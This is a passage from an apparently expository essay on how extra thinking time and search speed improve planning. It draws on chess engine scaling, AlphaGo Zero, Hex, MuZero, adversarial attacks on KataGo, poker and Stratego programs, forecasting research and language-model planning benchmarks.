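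Tuning is a third possible explanation. Developers keep the changes that win test games, and Stockfish's developers run many of their tests at 10 or 60 seconds a game. A program tuned this way could be best suited to those speeds and gain less from a much longer search. The value of a doubling fell below 70 Elo at about one million positions per move for Stockfish 8 and about four million for Houdini 3, so it clearly depends on the program. But tuning may not be the cause of this difference, since Stockfish 8 could have been closer to perfect play at the same number of positions.

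The same problem affects a comparison of nine versions of Stockfish. In five-second games from unequal openings, a 20 percent time advantage was worth 38 Elo to Stockfish 7 and 25 to Stockfish 15. The newer version might have benefited less because it was better tuned for short games or because it had fewer mistakes left to correct. To separate these explanations, someone would have to tune a program for very long games and see whether the curve moved.

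### Go with and without search

How much search helps in Go depends on how well the network plays without it. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, with and without search. Its rating was 3055 when it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability, and 5185 when it searched for five seconds per move.

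This 2,130-point difference is larger than the gain from all eleven of Houdini's doublings. By the Elo formula, the version without search would score about one point in 200,000 games. Nobody can measure that by playing the two versions against each other, so the figure must depend on results against opponents of intermediate strength. It is trustworthy only if the rating differences between successive opponents can be added together.

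Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. The older program, rated 3144, used search and ran on 176 graphics chips. AlphaGo Zero's network had therefore learned to choose moves almost as good without looking ahead.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search trials before each move in games against itself, and its network learned to predict the moves that the search preferred. The improved network then guided the next round of searches. Thinking time therefore improved both the current move and the program's future judgement. A serial speed-up during training could produce a better player, an effect that a test would miss if it only changed the time per move.

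Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", forced sequences of captures that can run across the board. AlphaGo Zero's network learned them only late in its training, well after it had discovered many subtler ideas. A ladder is easy to follow one move at a time but hard to judge at a glance, because its outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

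A program that gains Elo rating points from more thinking time does not necessarily become harder for every opponent to beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear counterexample in KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program at the time, playing against programs trained specifically to defeat it.

The attackers learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies. The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game by passing when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo ran just eight search trials per move, the attacker's win rate dropped to 15 percent, but the attacker had been planning as if KataGo played without search. Once it simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won 88 percent of games.

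Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until doing so couldn't change the result, and trained a second attacker. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the modified KataGo used no search, and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7 percent) when it used 4,096 trials per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and it was searching about seven times as much as the attacker.

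With ten million trials per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of its games against the attacker. That test used the original KataGo, without the rule against early passing, but the two versions are about equally strong. If we treat them as the same player, about 2,400 times as much search raised KataGo's win rate from about 4 percent to 28 percent, a gain of roughly 375 Elo, or 33 for each doubling of search.

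The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs easily beat the attacker. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player a single strength. The KataGo results don't contradict the large rating gains from search, but they limit what those gains mean. A program may gain hundreds of points against ordinary opponents and still lose to one that has found a specific weakness.

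More search failed to remove the weakness, probably because the network's policy and evaluations were both misleading about the ring. Training KataGo against the attack didn't fully remove it either. Human experts could learn the ring strategy and use it to beat several Go programs consistently, without help from a computer.

### Hex from random play to perfect play

Researchers can see the whole curve more easily in Hex, because they can shrink the board and compare programs with a perfect player. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Unlike chess, Hex can't end in a draw, which removes one complication.

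In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved about 2,800 copies at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games. He also included MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, as the zero point for the ratings, and the best networks matched it.

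On every board size, performance stayed level at first as training computation increased, then rose steadily, then levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo, with every player using the same small search of 64 positions. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much computation to reach perfect play. Jones found no sudden jumps in performance, though he had wondered whether they would occur when a network discovered some key insight. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

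He then kept the trained networks fixed and varied their search from one position to 512 on the 9 × 9 board. The results formed an S-shaped curve, so a given increase in thinking time helped most in the middle and much less at either end. A network's training determined where its curve lay on the scale.

Training and thinking time could also substitute for each other. A network with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, and this trade-off held until the search was down to a single position. If ten times the training is worth 500 Elo, 15 times the search should be worth about the same in the middle of the range, or about 128 Elo per doubling of thinking time.

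Jones had expected extra thinking time to require much less compute than extra training. On reflection, he suggested that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position the network might meet. Training still has a practical advantage, because it is done once and benefits every later game, whereas a search must start again for each new position.

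### Drawing random numbers

Jones noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two-thirds of the time, and that a very simple game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and whoever has the highest number wins. If one player draws m numbers and the other n, every number has the same chance of being the highest, so the first player wins with probability

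m / (m + n)

A player with twice as many draws wins with probability 2/3. A player with k times as much computation wins with probability k/(k + 1), which is 10/11 for k = 10. On the Elo scale, the lead is 400 × log₁₀ k, so each doubling adds about 120 points. Jones suggested that Hex might work in a similar way, with each player having a pool of strategies proportional in size to its computation and the better strategy winning. He treated this as a coincidence until someone found the same pattern in other games.

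The simple game doesn't match Jones's measurements exactly. Neumann and Gros point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) that if strength grows as a power of computation, the simple game corresponds to an exponent of 1 and Jones's slope to about 1.3. At Jones's slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in computation, a player with twice its opponent's computation should win about 70 percent of games, compared with 67 percent in the simple game. A player with ten times as much should win 95 percent, compared with 91 percent.

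Neumann and Gros also trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up four or five pieces. In these games the exponent was only about 0.55, so ten times as much training computation added about 220 Elo, and a player with twice its opponent's training computation should score only 59 percent. They couldn't explain the difference from Hex. They suggested that the games might behave differently, or that the results might differ because Jones varied the depth of his networks while they kept theirs fixed.

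The random-number game fits chess even less well. Houdini's gain from doubling the number of positions it searched had fallen to 120 Elo at about half a million positions per move, and it kept falling after that. In the random-number game, the order of the draws doesn't matter, so k parallel copies do as well as one player running k times as fast. Stockfish does better with extra time than with extra threads, so at least some of its search depends on earlier results.

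In Connect Four and Pentago, the Elo gain from more training computation stayed constant until the programs were close to perfect play. In Braun's chess program, the gain from more search began to shrink hundreds of Elo points below perfect play. The difference may arise because training improves a program's judgement, while search relies on the judgement it already has. This is a guess, because the games and programs also differ.

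### Speed against better judgement

Matches between old and new versions of Stockfish measure how much speed it takes to make up for worse judgement. At equal time, Stockfish 17 is clearly stronger than Stockfish 14. The developers gave the older version increasing amounts of extra time, in games that started from openings that favour one side.

| Stockfish 14's time | Stockfish 17's lead in 10-second games | Stockfish 17's lead in 60-second games |
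|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 Elo | 164 Elo |
| 4 times as much | 42 Elo | 88 Elo |
| 6 times as much | 7 Elo | 63 Elo |
| 8 times as much | −18 Elo | 46 Elo |

In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it. In 60-second games, the developers estimate that it needed about 16 times as much. They seem to have extrapolated this figure, since Stockfish 17 still led when Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time, the largest time advantage in the published results.

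The newer version's improvements were therefore equivalent to a sixfold speed-up in short games and about a sixteenfold speed-up in longer games. Its Elo lead at equal time was almost the same in both, but each doubling of thinking time raised the older version's Elo by less in the longer games, so it needed more doublings to catch up. Better move selection probably contributes, since Stockfish 17 needs to search fewer positions to look one ply deeper. If this pattern holds more widely, speeding up every player by the same factor would make a given advantage in judgement harder to overcome with speed alone.

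AlphaZero substitutes its network's judgement for search on a much larger scale. It examined 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish. In Silver and colleagues' 2018 matches, it still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, and so with about one ten-thousandth as many positions. In shogi, it won 46 percent of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time. However, AlphaZero did far more calculation on each position and ran on specialised chips that Stockfish and Elmo couldn't use, so these results don't show that it used less computation.

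*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, also reported that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo. Each program's improvement was measured against a baseline of Stockfish or Elmo playing with 40 milliseconds per move. If the finding is right, better judgement substituted for speed and also made speed more valuable.

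That comparison may have been unfair to Stockfish at longer thinking times. In the main match, Stockfish had a minute per move and a one-gigabyte table for storing its results. At 70 million positions a second, it examined about 4.2 billion positions per move, so the table had less than a quarter of a byte for each. The later tests of table size suggest that this would have weakened Stockfish somewhat, and more so at longer thinking times.

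Braun also compared two players that use the same kind of search. He trained a second network, with 13.4 times fewer weights, to imitate the first. The small network reached 2873 with 100,000 trials per move, and the larger one reached 2925 with 1,000. A hundred times as much search thus brought the small network roughly level with the larger one, given the margins of error. Small networks can usually run faster, so the difference in time would be less than a hundredfold.

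### Human players and the clock

A chess player who thinks ten times as fast could treat a three-minute game as if it lasted half an hour. The extra time could decide the game in a complicated position, but it wouldn't help when the player has only one sensible move, as may happen just after the opponent captures a piece.

People seem to judge fairly well when more thinking will help. *Position vs Time*, an article on the chess website Lichess, describes a study by Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) of 12.5 million games that people played on the site in 2019. To estimate how useful thinking was in each position, the researchers compared Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after a one-ply search with its estimate after a search of about 15 plies. Players tended to think longer when the deeper search changed the estimate more, although the extra time grew more slowly than the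 benefit. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely.

A player can't know beforehand what a deeper search will show, so the researchers also calculated the benefit a player should expect from it. Suppose one move saves a draw and all the others lose. If the player's quick estimate already favours the drawing move, thinking longer ends up changing nothing, but a player who isn't sure would still be wise to check. Thinking time followed this expected benefit more closely than it followed the actual benefit. The theory of the value of computation recommends the same calculation for programs.

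Spending ten seconds on a move matters little with ten minutes left, but it can lose the game with 20 seconds left. The researchers found that using up time hurt a player's chances more as the clock ran down, and that players allowed for this. A serial speed-up would reduce this harm throughout the game, so players could check doubtful positions that they now have to settle by instinct. Stronger players would probably use the extra thinking better, since they already judge better when to think.

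However, the study can't show how many Elo points they would gain, because Stockfish, not the players, did the deeper search. A player may recognise that a position needs thought, spend ten minutes on it, and still miss the move that Stockfish finds at 15 plies. The study also assumed that a player either completes the search or learns nothing from it. People usually learn something from a partial search, and may stop early once one move looks clearly better than the rest.

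## Planning with an imperfect model of the world

A chess program has perfect information about the game, however long it searches. The rules determine exactly what follows from each move, the whole board is visible, a finished game has a definite result, and the list of legal moves is complete. The ferry planner has none of these advantages. She can only estimate how many bookings a fare cut would bring, and she can't see her rival's accounts. She has to weigh this summer's revenue against her customers' goodwill next year. She also has no complete list of options, so she has to think of possibilities like hotel deals herself.

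She has a *world model* instead of rules. A world model is whatever a planner uses to predict what follows from an action. A serial speed-up lets her make more predictions with it before a deadline. It may also let her learn a little more from her old booking records, but it doesn't give her new ones. If the model is wrong, she may spend much of the extra time working out the consequences of its mistakes.

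### How errors compound

Suppose each predicted step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the rest of the plan. A plan of n steps is then right with probability p^n. A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step would get a 69-step plan right about half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Length at which a plan is right half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
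| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

Halving a world model's error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent per step roughly doubles the length of a plan that has an even chance of being right, from 69 steps to 138. Faster reasoning can't substitute for that accuracy. If there are two options per step and the planner examines every sequence, searching 138 steps ahead instead of 69 takes about 6 × 10^20 times as much computation, and at the 1 percent error rate the longer plan would be right only a quarter of the time.

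The formula rests on crude assumptions. Many errors are harmless, such as predicting 412 passengers when 405 turn up. Others do more damage than the formula accounts for, because each prediction starts from the last one, and the model may become less accurate once earlier errors have led it into an unfamiliar situation.

Another problem is that the more plans a planner compares, the more she tends to overestimate the one that looks best. Suppose a thousand ferry timetables would each earn $100,000, and her estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. If she examines ten timetables, the best will seem to earn about $115,000 on average, and if she examines all thousand, about $132,000. When plans differ in value, a wider search also finds better ones, so she will usually still gain. But if her model is much less accurate about some plans than about others,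 the apparent winners will tend to be the plans whose value it predicts least accurately.

### Replanning

A planner can limit compounding errors by taking one step, observing what happened and planning again. A ferry planner might draw up a ten-week schedule but revise it every Monday using the latest bookings. Her plan for the last nine weeks then only has to be accurate enough to help her choose the right schedule for next week.

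If a planner's predictions are 99 percent accurate per step, she has an even chance of going wrong somewhere in a 69-step plan that she follows without checking. If she checks after every step, she can respond to each surprise before taking the next step, though the expected number of surprises is still about 0.7. This helps only if she can still change course, and she can't undo some steps, such as selling a ship.

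Faster reasoning helps somewhat even when the model of the world is poor, because it allows more frequent replanning. A planner who needs a week to work out a full plan can't redo it every week and still have time for anything else. At 52 times the speed, the same plan takes a little over three hours. Once the planner can replan as often as new information arrives, further speed doesn't reduce the errors caused by the poor model.

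### MuZero in Go and in Atari games

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, can be used to test directly what more search does when the model is imperfect. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it differs from AlphaZero. During a search, AlphaZero used the rules to update the board, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses a learned neural network for all three. The rules still supply its legal moves in the actual position, but not in the positions it reaches during a search.

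MuZero plans using hidden states, which are lists of numbers, rather than predictions of what the board or screen will look like. One part of the network computes a hidden state from past observations. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces the next hidden state, along with any reward. A third estimates from a hidden state which actions are promising and what the outcome will be. Training adjusts all three parts so that the predicted rewards, choices and outcomes are accurate over five imagined steps. Monte Carlo tree search then runs on the hidden states.

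MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. Its training in Go used 800 search trials per move, which took about a tenth of a second. When both programs had up to ten seconds per Go move, a hundred times longer, MuZero kept improving and did as well as AlphaZero, which used the exact rules. A learned model can therefore support far longer searches than those it was trained on.

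The same test on 57 Atari video games gave a different result. MuZero had trained with 50 trials per search. Its average score rose slightly up to about 100 trials, then levelled off and eventually fell slightly. It played well even with a single trial, which amounts to playing the network's first choice.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model. This is plausible because Go has simple rules and no hidden information, while an Atari screen doesn't always show everything that determines what happens next. But the network may also have learned to choose good actions without search, as AlphaGo Zero's did to a large extent, or looking far ahead may not help much in these games. Telling these explanations apart would require replacing the learned model with an exact one.

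### Where planning helps

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, ran that experiment, among others, on MuZero. They used eight tasks: two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three tasks that involved controlling a simulated body. First they removed search from different parts of the system. In the table, zero is an untrained network's score and 100 percent is the full program's score.

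| What the program uses deep search for | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Working out what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Search at decision time added less than a tenth of the total and helped strongly in only two tasks, 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot (swinging a jointed pendulum upright).

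A further test, which did not include Go, gave trained programs up to 625 trials per decision, though most had trained with 50 or fewer. The median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal amount of search. Scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, fell in the small Pac-Man game, and showed no clear change in the rest.

When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, the median improvement over the normal search was only about two points, even with 625 trials. Model error therefore explains why too much search lowered scores, but in most of these tasks it doesn't explain why more search helped so little. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. Its score more than doubled, but the simulator had an unfair advantage because it also revealed hidden facts, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

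A further experiment used an exact simulator with a different search, which examined every action in turn instead of following the network's suggestions, and performance fell sharply. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, evaluating each one and choosing the highest value worked much worse than taking the network's first choice. The network had been trained on few positions that follow from actions it would never choose, so it probably misjudged the value of those positions, leading the search to choose actions whose values were overestimated. The ferry planner would face the same danger if she estimated the profit from every imaginable timetable, including ones unlike any that a company has run.

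Searching with the real simulator helped more than searching with the learned model when programs trained on a few Pac-Man mazes had to play in new ones. With the learned model, scores rose slightly up to 125 trials and then fell sharply. With the simulator, the gains were larger and lasted longer, but scores levelled off far below those of a program trained directly on the new mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 trials.

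These results suggest that, at least in tasks like these, faster reasoning would help little at the moment of decision and more during training. Hamrick and colleagues warn that many popular test environments may not require much reasoning. Speed at the moment of decision might help more on harder problems, as the Go results suggest.

### Less data, shorter plans

A planner with an inaccurate model can sometimes do better by looking less far ahead, even with unlimited computation. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as overfitting, the error of reading too much into a small sample.

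A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 controls the planning horizon. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, so the planner looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The planner builds a model by trying each action n times in each state and counting what follows. It then finds the best *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, according to that model. The policy is judged by how well it does in the real environment, which has its own, longer horizon.

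If the planner considers only immediate rewards and knows what they are, errors about what happens next can't mislead it, and there is only one policy it could choose. As γ rises, later rewards count for more, and more policies could be best, depending on what the model predicts. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a long enough horizon, at least 256 of them could be best. A planner with little data is then choosing among hundreds of policies on weak evidence.

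They also prove an upper limit on how much the planner loses compared with the best policy, which holds with high probability. It has two parts. The first is the cost of short-sightedness, which falls to zero as the planning horizon approaches the real one. The second is the cost of the bad model, which is proportional to

1/(1 − γ)² × √(L/n)

where L grows slowly with the number of policies that could win. Going from a 10-step horizon to a 100-step one multiplies the first factor by 100. To cancel that, the planner would need at least 10,000 times as much data. This limit covers the worst case, and real losses are usually much smaller, but it shows why the best horizon lengthens as data accumulates.

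Experiments tested the prediction in small random environments with a true discount factor of 0.99. As the planning horizon lengthened, the chosen policies always scored better in the estimated model, but in the real environment they improved at first and then got worse. When the model was estimated from more samples, real performance peaked at a longer horizon.

Suppose the ferry planner has seen her rival respond to a fare cut only twice. A plan that depends on the rival's responses over the next three years would rely heavily on those two events. Thinking 52 times as fast would let her complete that plan sooner, and may tempt her to follow it, but she would still have only two observations. She might do better to spend the extra time testing a shorter plan against many different models that fit her records, though this testing has diminishing returns.

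Planning over a short horizon may sacrifice little performance even when the model is accurate. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, a follow-up study, identifies features of an environment's rewards and state transitions that limit this loss. In such environments, a faster planner gains less from looking further ahead, however good its model.

### Why hidden information changes the search

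The value of a chess move depends only on what can happen afterwards, but in games with hidden information, such as poker, it also depends on what the player would have done with different cards.

Suppose the pot in a poker game holds $100, and one player can bet another $100 or give up the pot. He holds an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one the other half, and his opponent can't see which.

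| His policy | Opponent's best reply to a bet | His average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Bet only the unbeatable hand | Fold | $50 |
| Bet every hand | Call | $50 |
| Bet the unbeatable hand and half the worthless ones | Either | $75 |

In the last row, a third of his bets are bluffs. If his opponent calls, she wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two-thirds of the time. That averages zero, so calling and folding are equally good for her. Whether he should bluff with a worthless hand therefore depends on how often he bets good hands and how often she believes he does. He wouldn't find this policy by thinking only about the cards he actually holds, even if he thought for a thousand times as long.

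Poker programs handle hidden cards by tracking every hand each player might hold. In Texas hold'em a player has two private cards, so there are only 1,326 possible hands. Libratus, which beat top professionals at the two-player game, and Pluribus, which reached superhuman strength with more players, both used methods of this kind to search during play.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they work only when there is little of it. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and learns an enemy piece's rank only when that piece fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

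The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation. Its seven players talk in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. Cicero, a program Meta presented in 2022, predicted the other players' moves, partly from their messages, and planned its own orders in response. Its planning stayed close to how people play, because a plan that assumes perfectly rational allies is of little use with human ones.

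### What search added in Stratego

DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, used no search. DeepMind (2022) said that the game was too complex for Monte Carlo tree search, and that modelling an opponent's pieces would be ineffective early on, when the program knows little about them. Instead, its training steered it towards a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit in the long run.

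DeepNash won 42 of 50 Stratego games on the Gravon website in 2022 and reached the top three in the site's ranking. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion quoted in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), expected it to do very well at the World Championship. Sokota and colleagues are less impressed, because most strong players had left Gravon by then. In demonstration games at the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

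Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, does search. Before each move, a *belief network* generates plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, based on the game so far. For each candidate move, the program simulates play from these arrangements, using its own network for both sides, and estimates who is winning after up to 40 plies. It averages the results, shifts some probability towards the moves that did well, and picks a move at random according to the revised probabilities. The randomness makes the program harder to predict, as bluffing does for a poker player.

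The Stratego AI Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, even though he could study its play between games and it couldn't adapt to his. It searched for about 1.26 seconds per move, less time than human players usually take.

| Simulated continuations and depth | Seconds per move | Elo |
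|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200, to 10 plies | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000, to 10 plies | 0.46 | 2189 |
| 200, to 40 plies | 0.50 | 2189 |
| 1,000, to 40 plies | 1.26 | 2218 |

The full search took about 315 times as long as using the network alone and gained 123 Elo, or about 15 per doubling of time. That is far less than in chess, but Sokota and colleagues caution that Elo fits Stratego poorly. Strong players have to randomise, which narrows the gaps between them. They also say their method can't keep improving indefinitely with more computation, because each search imitates a single step of training. A different method might make better use of a faster machine. The ratings have margins of error of up to about 45 points, too large to show whether the gain per doubling shrank as the search got longer.

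The full program penalizes its search for straying too far from the network's original choices. Without this penalty, the same 1.26-second search lowered the program's rating to 1733, which is 362 points below the network alone. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had overfitted to quirks of its own network, which played both sides in the simulations, so it found moves that beat that network but not other opponents.

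At least in this program, a poor model of how the opponent would play could do more damage than a poor model of which hidden pieces the opponent had. When the team replaced the belief network with one that assumed the opponent moved at random, the rating fell to 2148, still above that of the network alone.

Matches against a human player, Niemeijer, also suggest that search helps. They were played in Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The network alone beat him by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search it won by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although he had already learned something of its style in the first match.

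Two results from 2026 show that hidden information alone doesn't determine whether a program should search. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, present a program that relies on search to play Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, at a superhuman level. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network by plain self-play for a real-time strategy game that requires long-term planning under hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. In that game, much of the apparent planning seems to happen during training.

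All of these systems had accurate simulators of their games, so they could play as many practice games as their hardware allowed. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games. The ferry planner sees only one summer a year, so even a network that could learn her job perfectly from 160 million summers would be little help to her.

### When nobody supplies the score or the list of moves

A game with hidden cards still has a definite winner. In business or politics, a planner usually has to choose a measure of success, such as this year's revenue, that only partly captures what she wants. More search finds plans that score higher on that measure. Some of them will also serve her real goals better, but others will raise the measure at the expense of those goals. For example, a plan might increase this year's revenue by raising fares until the island's residents petition for a bridge. This is similar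 to the problem with the thousand timetables, but here the error is in the goal instead of the predictions.

The rules of a board game determine the available moves, but a planner in the real world has to think of its own options. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) draws on research into human experts, who rarely compare every option. A firefighter planning a difficult rescue imagines attaching a harness in several places and considers whether each would hurt the victim. He knows from experience which attachments are worth imagining. Novices reason more laboriously and often still do badly, because they don't know what is relevant. Extra time helps a planner who can generate good options. If it also helps the planner invent them, a serial speed-up could be worth more than results from board games suggest.

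### Limits on forecasting

Some systems resist prediction even when the model is correct, because small errors in the starting data grow. Suppose the error doubles every period. If it starts at e and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts for

log₂(E/e)

periods. Data ten times as accurate adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 periods. If the doubling time were two days, that would be less than a week. Data a thousand times as accurate would add ten periods, or 20 days.

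This limit is much stricter than the one for independent errors, where cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the useful plan about ten times as long. Once the planner has extracted all the useful information from her data, faster thought alone does not extend the useful plan, though it can help her reach that point. A weather forecaster with more computation can run a finer simulation, or run it many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results spread, and finish before the weather arrives.

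Sotala responds to this objection to powerful AI from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates until everything beyond a certain time is a blur. "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates," Lawrence wrote. Sotala accepts that such limits exist and may apply to human societies as well as to weather, but he argues that people need not be anywhere near them.

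His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. The best participants, called "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. If errors in politics doubled every 20 days, forecasting 200 days further ahead with the same accuracy would have required starting data about a thousand times as accurate. The superforecasters plainly had no such data, so the other participants must have fallen well short of the accuracy the evidence allowed.

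It is less clear that thinking faster would close such a gap. Superforecasters worked slowly and carefully. When asked whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, one first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years, then listed the ways it could have got there. Thinking faster would give someone time to do this for every question. But superforecasters also gained from sharing information in teams, which depends on having more people, and Sotala expects AI to gain partly from better-quality thinking, by holding more factors in mind at once than the about three that people manage.

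One of his examples also shows that thinking alone can miss things. When Poland moved to a market economy, a professor predicted its path fairly well from inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1 percent to perhaps 10 percent. It rose more slowly, which he attributed to the government closing fewer unproductive plants than it had promised. The professor could have considered that possibility in advance, and a faster thinker might have, but neither could have known how cautious the government would be until it acted.

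A strategy can still be useful without a long forecast. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who distinguish unpredictable domains from those where skill is useless. They put long-term political forecasting in the second group, since Tetlock's earlier research found experts no better at it than newspaper readers. Poker and warfare are also highly uncertain, but the best moves in both reliably improve the chance of success. The bluffing player can't predict who will win the next hand, but his policy earns 50% more than either alternative. Similarly, the ferry planner can keep cash in reserve and avoid long leases without knowing which summer will be bad.

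Sotala also points out that superforecasters may not be able to foresee an attack like that of September 11, 2001, but once it has happened, they can forecast much of what follows, such as whether the United States will threaten military action. Such a shock favours a fast planner, because everyone's old plans no longer apply and everyone has the same few facts for making new ones.

He concludes that limits on prediction don't do much to limit what AI could do. His evidence supports the weaker claim that forecasts could be better than those humans make now, but doesn't show how much better. It also suggests that thought alone can't produce some of that improvement. Weather forecasters become good because they soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never find out and learn much less from experience. An analyst who thought 52 times as fast could study each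 case for longer, but would wait just as long to learn how it turned out.

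## Whether longer reasoning makes language models plan better

Game-playing programs usually search with separate code that decides which sequence of moves to examine next. A general language model can plan entirely in the text it writes. It proposes an action, writes down what would follow, checks the result against the goal, and goes back if something is wrong. Developers call models trained to do this before answering *reasoning models*. A faster reasoning model could write more before a deadline, so experiments that vary the length of the reasoning indicate how a serial speed-up would affect planning.

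Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, shows how this works. Block C is on block A, and block B is on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only a block with nothing on top of it can move. A model might start by putting B on C, which achieves half the goal. Its reasoning then shows that A is underneath both other blocks, so it undoes the move and puts C on the table, B on C, and A on B.

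A search program with an exact simulator reliably tracks where every block is and never tries an illegal move. The language model may lose track of block C on top of A and move A anyway, and everything it writes after that describes a position that doesn't exist. The model also controls when it abandons a line of moves and when it stops. Given ten times as long, it may stop early or repeat itself instead of doing ten times as much searching, as a search program would.

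### Planning benchmarks

The best language models now solve nearly all of PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks that includes Blocksworld and parcel delivery. Many researchers argued for several years that language models couldn't plan, and much of their evidence came from PlanBench. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averages 97 percent without help on four of the PlanBench task sets, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averages about 77 percent.

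PlanBench's tasks are small, however. Its Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces 360 new tasks in eight domains, based on the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some have hundreds of blocks and need plans of more than a thousand steps. A separate program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, even if a shorter one existed.

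They also wrote a second version of each task that replaced all the names with random strings, so that a model couldn't rely on knowing what a truck or a block is. For comparison, they ran conventional planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks.

| Planner | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
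| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In four of the eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the puzzle from its structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. In the other four, it solved 141 tasks with normal names and 134 with random names, so memory can't explain most of its success.

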